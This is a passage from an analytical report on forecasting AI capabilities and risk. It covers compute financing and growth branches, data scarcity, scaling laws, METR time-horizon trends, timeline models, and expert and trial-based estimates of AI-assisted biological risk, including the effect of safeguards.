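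Until the autumn, investors seemed willing to finance AI compute. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an Anthropic building program. Anthropic had announced the program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Of the debt, $34.5 billion was for chips. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that amount, for which the supplier Broadcom had promised to absorb losses, and 8.5% on a smaller part without that promise. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

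AI shares then fell, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and about returns on AI spending. A fall in chip companies' value could also weaken the guarantees that made Anthropic's loans cheap. The cloud companies need outside money more than before. In June, Epoch AI reported that their capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

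Sales data don't yet suggest a slowdown. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centers. If Nvidia's customers also got 49% more performance per dollar, the company sold about three times as much computing power as a year before. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. But buyers ordered the chips behind Nvidia's revenue before the worst of the share falls, so a financing squeeze would affect sales only later. The events of the autumn justify giving slow growth more weight, but not assuming that it has begun.

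Limits on power and construction also take time to affect compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build and costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than ten in 2027. In November 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire (November 2026) reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that they sided against the industry in nearly every one. Most of the large sites that these measures block would have opened in late 2028 or later, so the votes matter more for growth near the end of the decade than for 2027. Developers can also avoid the restrictions by building elsewhere.

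Memory is already scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, limited AI chip production in 2025. Memory now makes up 63% of AI chips' component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of all available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). AI companies can outbid phone makers for the other half, but that would only about double AI's memory supply. After that, AI chip production can grow only as fast as manufacturers make more memory or chip designers find ways to use less of it.

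### Published forecasts of a slowdown

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) combine several of these limits into one argument. Investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once when returns are so uncertain, so they will spend in stages and look at the results before going further. Each stage takes longer than the last, because renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five.

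Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's spending on compute was then growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Because of the longer waits, Edelman and Ho expect one around 2035 instead. They acknowledge that the effect could be half as large. Developers can also sometimes build faster than usual, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

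Spending has not slowed so far. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Edelman and Ho's forecast of a slowdown "soon" has therefore not come true for OpenAI, the company they used as their example. This does not refute their argument, because the longest delays they predict begin at around $300 billion, where existing chip factories no longer suffice.

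OpenAI's projections, which Whitfill and colleagues used for their slowdown branch, give a later date, about 2028. To convert the company's dollar figures to operations, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that hardware would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. The projections end in 2030, so the researchers extended the final year's growth beyond that. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, estimates a similar date from chip counts. The raw speed of leading training systems was on course to rise about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, a pace the essay argues is unlikely to last.

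### How much data is left

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow 50% by 2030. Images, audio and video might triple the data available for training. After allowing for data quality, repeated use and other uncertainties, Epoch AI estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens in 2030. That would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

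The range is about 50-fold in tokens but more than 3,000-fold in compute. A common rule of thumb explains why. It gives a model about 20 training tokens for each parameter, or adjustable number, and counts six operations per parameter per token. For D tokens the model has D/20 parameters, so

C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 D².

For 400 trillion tokens, this gives about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's lower figure. Using 100 times as much compute requires only ten times as much data.

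The date when training exhausts the stock of human text therefore depends heavily on compute, and any forecast of a single year assumes a compute path, even if unstated. If the largest run is at 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2026 and grows fivefold a year, it passes the lower limit in early 2028 and the upper one in 2033. If it is instead at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows threefold a year, the dates are 2031 and 2038.

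The date also matters less now because developers increasingly train on material that their own models produce. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for later training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score on each attempt, so the developer supplies the tasks and the scoring while the model generates most of the material. DeepMind took a similar approach earlier with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system, using most of the training compute to simulate games that served as the system's data.

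Genewein and colleagues think such methods may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly. These methods partly replace the need for data with a need for compute, since every generated token takes computation to produce. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep up their pace of scaling reinforcement learning for only one or two years before running short of compute.

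A token count is a poor measure of how scarce data is, because a trillion generated tokens may mostly repeat what a model has already learned, while ten thousand well-made programming tasks with automatic checks may improve it a lot. A forecaster who uses data as a driver of the forecast should specify which kind is scarce, such as fresh human text or tasks with checkable answers, and should expect worse measurements of it than of compute.

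### Turning the trend into branches

A forecaster can estimate the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of training compute against time and taking the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The most common error is to then use the confidence interval of that slope as the range for future growth. The interval measures how precisely the data determine the slope if growth follows one straight line. It doesn't account for a change in the growth rate, so a long record with little scatter produces a narrow interval even when a limit is a year away. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the same warning about their own extrapolation of AI capabilities, which ignores whatever is driving the trend.

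Extrapolating the compute trends visible in mid-2020 would have given inaccurate forecasts. Epoch AI fitted two trends to the data available then. Compute for notable models of all kinds had grown 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8), and compute for models among the ten largest at their release had grown 6.9-fold a year (5.9 to 8.0). Compute for notable models then grew about 4.4-fold a year between early 2022 and May 2024, which is above the first interval. Compute for the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which is below the second.

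The fits also depend on judgement calls. The 4.2 estimate leaves out two versions of AlphaGo with unusually high compute, and including them lowers it to 3.3. Estimates from short periods at least have intervals wide enough to reflect their uncertainty. The interval for the 4.4 estimate runs from 1.5 to 11.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the estimates for the largest recent runs are mostly informal and uncertain.

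Past misses offer a rough way to widen the interval. On a natural logarithmic scale, the two fits from 2020 missed by ln(6.9/4.2) ≈ 0.50 and ln(4.4/3.2) ≈ 0.32, a typical error of about 0.42. Suppose the forecaster centers her distribution on 3.2-fold growth, the figure for constant run length. Its own interval of 2.3 to 4.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19. Errors from separate sources combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

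√(0.19² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.46.

The 90% interval becomes 1.5 to 6.8. Two misses are weak evidence for the 0.42, but leaving it out means assuming that trends never change.

The extra width matters a lot because growth compounds. Over four years, growth of 4 to 6 times a year multiplies the total by 256 to about 1,300, while growth of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year multiplies it by about 5 to 2,100.

The forecaster now divides the range into three branches, using growth of 2-fold, 3-fold and 4.5-fold a year as convenient typical rates. The boundaries between branches are halfway between these rates on a logarithmic scale, at 2.45 and 3.67. A bell curve on that scale, centered on 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.46, gives the three branches probabilities of 28%, 34% and 38%.

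She should then ask what each branch would require. The spending column below starts from OpenAI's $50 billion in 2026. It assumes that operations per dollar keep improving by 49% a year, that run length stays constant, and that the share of compute going to the largest run triples.

| Branch | Typical growth per year | Growth over four years | Spending needed in 2030 | Weight from the curve | Adjusted weight |
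|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (below 2.45×) | 2× | 16× | $54 billion | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Middle (2.45–3.67×) | 3× | 81× | $270 billion | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Fast (above 3.67×) | 4.5× | about 410× | $1.4 trillion | 0.38 | 0.25 |

In the fast branch, one company would spend more on compute in 2030 than the whole industry spends on capital in 2026. That is possible, given that AI revenue more than tripled in eight months, but it is hard to reconcile with the fall in share prices and the shortage of memory. The slow branch requires hardly any increase in spending, so even a long slump in investment might not push growth far below the rate in that branch. The adjusted weights in the last column are a judgement based on these considerations, and another forecaster could reasonably give the fast branch a weight of 0.15 or 0.35.

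Some futures fit none of the typical growth rates. A war over Taiwan's chip factories or an international ban on large training runs could stop growth almost completely, and 2-fold growth would represent that badly. Such events should have their own branch if the forecaster gives them more than a few percent probability. Uncertainty also remains within each branch. When Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, it accounted for uncertainty both between and within scenarios. It used conservative, median and aggressive scenarios up to 2030, and gave each an 80% interval for the uncertainties that all three shared, such as hardware prices and run length.

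A forecaster can then split each compute branch by whether data is scarce, but the probability of scarcity should differ between branches. By the rule of thumb above, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens. Four years of slow compute growth would raise that to about 160 trillion, middle growth to 370 trillion and fast growth to 830 trillion. Only the fast-growth figure exceeds the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the 2030 data stock. If the largest undisclosed run is already at 10²⁸ FLOP, the tokens needed would exceed the bottom of that range in all three branches.

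## From compute and data to capability

At the middle branch's rate, training compute would grow 81-fold in four years. The forecaster still needs to know what a model trained with that much compute could do. Researchers can predict quite well how accurately it will predict text.

### What a cap on data costs

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts on average. A *scaling law* is a formula that gives the loss from the model's size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the loss is about

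L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

No model could remove the 1.69, because human text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute for N parameters and D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. A developer can use extra compute for more parameters, more tokens or both.

Suppose a developer gets 100 times as much compute. The last column shows the removable part of the loss, everything above 1.69.

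| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.111 |
| Model and data both grow | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.056 |
| Data capped, only the model grows | 100 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.085 |

When compute grows a hundredfold, the removable loss halves if model size and data grow together, but falls by only a quarter, to 0.085, if data is capped. Even an infinitely large model would only lower it to 0.077 under the cap. A developer with enough data could have reached 0.085 with about six times the starting compute, so the cap wastes most of the increase.

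A shortage of text would affect the forecaster's own branches much less. Even in the fast branch, a run capped at 400 trillion tokens, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, would reach the same loss as a balanced run with half the compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that is a delay of less than six months. The shortage therefore requires only a small correction to the compute branch, provided the formula holds for models far larger than any Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The formula does not cover a shortage of programming tasks with automatic checks, which might matter more.

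### Effective compute and the time horizon

Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. If compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. This calculation treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more compute, which is convenient but only roughly true.

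Loss is an average over all tokens, most of them easy to predict, so a forecaster can't tell from a fall of 0.05 whether a model can now repair a database. Reinforcement learning also makes models better at tasks without necessarily making them better at predicting ordinary text. Forecasters therefore need a measure of capability based on tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the time horizon for this purpose, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In one form, the probability of success on a task of length t is

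P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off with length. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

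### From brains to time horizons

Well before anyone measured time horizons, forecasters were comparing the compute that a capability requires with the compute that developers can afford. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that used biology to estimate the compute required for transformative AI. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has performed some 10²⁴ by the time a person is in their thirties. All the animal nervous systems in evolutionary history might have performed 10⁴¹. Cotra placed further *biological anchors* between these, based on training neural networks about as powerful as a brain, and weighted the anchors to get a probability distribution for the compute required. She forecast affordable compute separately, from spending and hardware prices. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the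 probability that someone could afford the required compute by then. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the resources a brain uses are a poor guide to what an artificial system needs, because engineers rarely reach a result the way evolution did. The anchors were also so far apart that the forecast date depended heavily on how Cotra weighted them, which was a matter of judgement. Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress may have harmed the forecast as much. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years, whereas a threefold annual gain in efficiency halves it in less than eight months.

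Later models still compare the compute required with the compute available, but they don't base the requirement on biology. The Direct Approach (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, estimates how low a model's loss must fall before a judge would need a very long passage to tell its writing from a person's, then uses a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that loss. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) links effective compute to the share of work that AI can automate, and lets investors spend the proceeds of automation on more chips. Because GATE calculates compute itself, a forecaster who wants to use compute as an external input has to set its path by hand.

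The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains the most recent of these, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used the time horizon to set the effective compute required. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this method serviceable but very weak, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The required horizon has also changed a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one year because a single new model had impressed him.

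In August the group added a second way to set the requirement, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. A third method, based on revenue, produced a similar date. The group's overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. The agreement between methods is mildly reassuring, though all three feed into much the same model.

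### Why halving compute growth should halve progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model is simpler, and a reader can follow it on one page. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, E the compute used for experiments, and A the multiplier from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume, first, that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

Second, they assume that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute and on how far algorithms have already come:

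dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles down. Were algorithms to grow too fast, the denominator would outrun the numerator and slow them again. The growth rates then satisfy

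growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this balance is half restored within months of a disturbance, so they ignore the transition.

Now let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The horizon grows at γ times the combined growth of C and A. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute R, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R.

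From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With λ/β fixed, γ must also have been constant, which requires F to be a power law. As long as F remains a power law, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

The constant of proportionality is close to 1. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which gives 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89. They also reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models.

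A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3-fold a year. The growth rates in the formula are logarithmic, so halving one means taking the square root of the annual factor. If compute growth slows from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the horizon's growth rate also halves, and its doubling time rises from 7 months to 14.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by fitting a single slope to 30 data points from two model families. To correct for the imbalance between model size and data, they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla law, much as the capped run above counted as six times the starting compute rather than a hundred. After that correction, a slightly bent curve, with γ falling as compute rises, fitted better than the straight line, explaining 97% of the variation rather than 95%.

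Under OpenAI's compute projections, the straight-line version forecasts a two-year delay in AI's ability to do one-week tasks, while the bent version forecasts a seven-year delay.

For one-month tasks, the straight-line version gives a delay of four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. For example, if compute growth halves two years from now, the time remaining at that point doubles. A milestone due in three and a half years on the old trend is then delayed by one and a half years, and one due in five years is delayed by three.

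The weakest assumption is that only compute limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% rather than 50%. But the model rules out a software-only speed-up, in which AI systems do so much of the research that algorithms improve rapidly without more chips, so that progress could be fast even if compute grew slowly.

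### Did compute keep pace in 2026?

Recent measurements are a harder test of the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, models would handle 167-hour tasks, a month of full-time work, around September 2027, well before the trend date of 2029 and even further before 2033.

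If horizon and compute grew at the same rate, research compute would be growing tenfold a year, as horizon is, but it is growing more slowly. OpenAI's compute is growing roughly fourfold a year, which in the model gives a horizon doubling time of 6 months. Anthropic's may be growing sixfold a year, counting both its spending and better chips, which gives 4.6 months. Faster compute growth accounts for some of the acceleration but leaves a good deal of it unexplained.

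The tasks have changed too. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or by about a fifth, although the models were much the same. That effect is too small to explain a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

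That defence still has a gap, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that were at least eight hours long, and estimated how long the rest would take. If it overestimates times for the longest tasks more than for the others, growth will look too fast. The November set contains much longer tasks.

The old task set also shows when the acceleration began. On those tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was already 3.6 months (109 days), the same as the November 2026 figure. The seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019. Most of the speedup relative to that trend came with the first *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began improving faster at about that time, but cautions that the gain may not extend to tasks whose answers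 are hard to check.

Reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of training compute, so the compute used for it could grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, made this argument and predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The November measurements show no such slowdown yet. If the essay is right, today's ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is unlikely to last.

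AI's own contribution to research could also explain faster capability growth. METR spent more than two months examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public time-horizon trend doesn't show a comparable jump since 2025, but the Anthropic estimate used a different index and included unreleased models.

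Research help from AI is unlikely to explain the whole departure from the seven-month trend. If compute grows fourfold a year, the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers implies that the effective research workforce would have to grow about 170-fold a year to sustain a 3.6-month doubling time. More likely, γ has risen, at least for tasks with checkable answers. Proportionality may still hold in the new period with a different constant, but forecasters have less than three years of data for estimating that constant.

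AI also looks best on checkable tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on the company's own research work rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, but it doubled roughly every five months, a pace similar to the benchmark's.

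The same curve puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Those figures lie far outside the data, but they are consistent with Naam's claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. Tasks that require judgement are even harder for models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

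### The shape of the growth curve

So far, the horizon has doubled at regular intervals when effective compute has grown steadily. If AI eventually matches people at work of any length, its horizon would have no upper limit, so at some point the doublings would have to come faster and faster.

The AI Futures Model has a parameter that sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. A researcher who helped develop the time horizon measure warned in a note for METR that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

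Small changes in doubling time from one doubling to the next can greatly alter a forecast. Suppose the time horizon's next doubling takes 3.6 months. Ten doublings take 36 months if the pace is constant, 23 months if each takes 10% less time than the last, and 57 months if each takes 10% more. In the accelerating case, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. A few noisy measurements can't distinguish these curves, and a good fit to past data is no reason to trust their long-range forecasts. Coding uplift makes the August version of the model less dependent on the rate at which doubling times change, since forecasters disagree less about the uplift an automated coder would bring.

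Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's findings at Anthropic into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. They then discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold estimate. In those that remained, the median date for an AI that outperforms a company's entire human research staff was February 2027. Adding an estimate of a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the dates later again.

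All of them now expect such a system in 2027. Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from new evidence, but here it depends heavily on one redacted estimate and on outcomes the model rarely produces. The model had also just made a wrong prediction, and Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

### From a compute branch to a probability

For a compute branch, the forecaster needs the probability that AI reaches a stated threshold by a stated date. Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the date is late 2030. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon has to double about 6.2 times (log₂(2,000 / 27)).

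In the middle branch, compute triples every year, so it doubles 6.3 times in four years. Let r be the number of horizon doublings per doubling of research compute. The record up to 2025 suggests that r is about 1. The recent pace suggests about 1.7, because the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year with compute growing fourfold a year, or two doublings. The forecaster might settle on 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4. She also allows a standard deviation of one doubling for errors in the starting horizon.

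The expected gain in the middle branch is 1.3 × 6.3 ≈ 8.2 doublings, two more than she needs. The standard deviation is

√((0.4 × 6.3)² + 1²) ≈ 2.7.

Two doublings are about 0.75 standard deviations, which on a bell curve gives a 77% chance of reaching the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for each branch, assuming that total research compute grows at the same rate as the largest training run.

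| Branch | Compute doublings | Expected horizon doublings | Chance of reaching threshold | Chance if r is exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (2× a year) | 4.0 | 5.2 | 30% | 1% |
| Middle (3×) | 6.3 | 8.2 | 77% | 55% |
| Fast (4.5×) | 8.7 | 11.3 | 92% | 99% |

If she fully trusted the long-run ratio r, compute growth would almost determine her forecast in the slow and fast branches. Her doubts about r bring the forecasts for the branches closer together, so she would learn less from finding out which branch occurred.

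The choice of tasks has an equally large effect. If the harm depends on work that resembles OpenAI's internal research more than METR's benchmark, the starting horizon is closer to 2.2 hours than to 27, and the threshold is 9.8 doublings away. Under the same growth assumptions, the three probabilities fall to 1%, 28% and 66%.

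## Estimating harm once the capability is given

In the middle branch, the forecaster gives AI a 77% chance of reaching her threshold by late 2030. She now needs the probability that the harm occurs if AI reaches it. The opening example used an invented figure of 10%. She can't get a real one from a trend line, because catastrophes of this kind have never happened. Forecasters instead ask experts for the number, model the steps that lead from the capability to the harm, or split an argument that the harm will occur into premises and put a probability on each.

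Whichever she chooses, the harm estimate has to be conditional on the capability she has just forecast. Most published estimates are conditional on something like a virology test score or novices' success in a laboratory, and a 2,000-hour time horizon on software tasks doesn't show whether those conditions are met. She has to either forecast the test score from compute as well or ask experts how much harm they would expect from a system with that horizon.

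### Asking experts

Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the probability of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028, first unconditionally and then under thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026. The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Some other capabilities had effects of about the same size, and the generalists gave similar answers.

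If the risk is 1.5% when the condition holds, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance that it holds (0.3 / 1.5), even if the risk is otherwise zero. Group medians need not satisfy this limit exactly, but the low overall figure made sense for people who thought the capability was years away. However, o3 reached it within months, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

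Anyone who stood by their answers should then have raised their overall forecast towards 1.5%. There is weak evidence that experts did not. After the o3 result, Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and the median was again 0.3%, although the question defined an outbreak more broadly. They surveyed a different group, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But people asked to imagine AI matching top virologists may picture a more dangerous world than the one in which it actually happens, which would make their conditional risk estimates too high.

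### Testing one link with novices

Much of the experts' concern rests on the belief that AI can teach laboratory skills to novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks, without technical instruction, on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

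Four of the AI users (5.2%) and five of the others (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

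The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The strongest models available in late 2026 are considerably more capable than those in the trial.

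Superforecasters came closest to predicting the result, with median forecasts of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues call the differences somewhat noisy. Still, people who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn, which would be a reason not to leave this part of the forecast entirely to specialists.

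Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and re-estimated the risk of a large outbreak. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change was reasonable because the trial could establish little about moderate effects.

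Parry and colleagues also asked what people would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of AI users completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold rise in success therefore raised the risk only about fourfold. These answers are more useful than a single conditional risk, because the forecaster can combine them with her own view of what AI will be able to do. If she gives the three success rates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the risk is

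0.5 × 0.3% + 0.3 × 0.7% + 0.2 × 1.3% = 0.62%.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticised studies in this field as early-stage and often speculative. The trial answers that criticism for one step from capability to harm. Estimates of how many people would want to misuse the skill, and how often they would succeed outside a well-stocked laboratory, still rely on judgement.

### Stating the safeguards

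A conditional risk also depends on what people do to prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year, falling to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place. Under the first, AI companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Under the second, companies that sell synthetic DNA would be legally required to screen customers and orders.

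By these medians, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. A forecaster who writes down only "risk given the capability" could mean 1.25% or 0.4%, and a colleague who picks up her number can't tell which. If K is the capability and S the safeguards, she needs

P(H | K) = P(H | K, S) P(S | K) + P(H | K, not S) P(not S | K).

If the risk is 0.4% with both safeguards in force and 1.25% otherwise, a 40% chance that both are in force gives an overall risk of 0.4 × 0.4% + 0.6 × 1.25% = 0.91%. If a government then passes a screening law, the forecaster can change the 40% and keep the other two estimates. Without separate estimates, she might lower the risk to account for safeguards that the experts had already considered.

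The 40% must be the chance of safeguards in a world where AI has the capability. That chance might be higher than it is today, because dangerous test results could push companies and governments to act. It might also be lower, because a model that anyone can download may reach the same capability some months later, and its developer can't enforce protections on other people's computers. The 0.4% is the experts' opinion of how well the safeguards would work.

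### Building a causal chain

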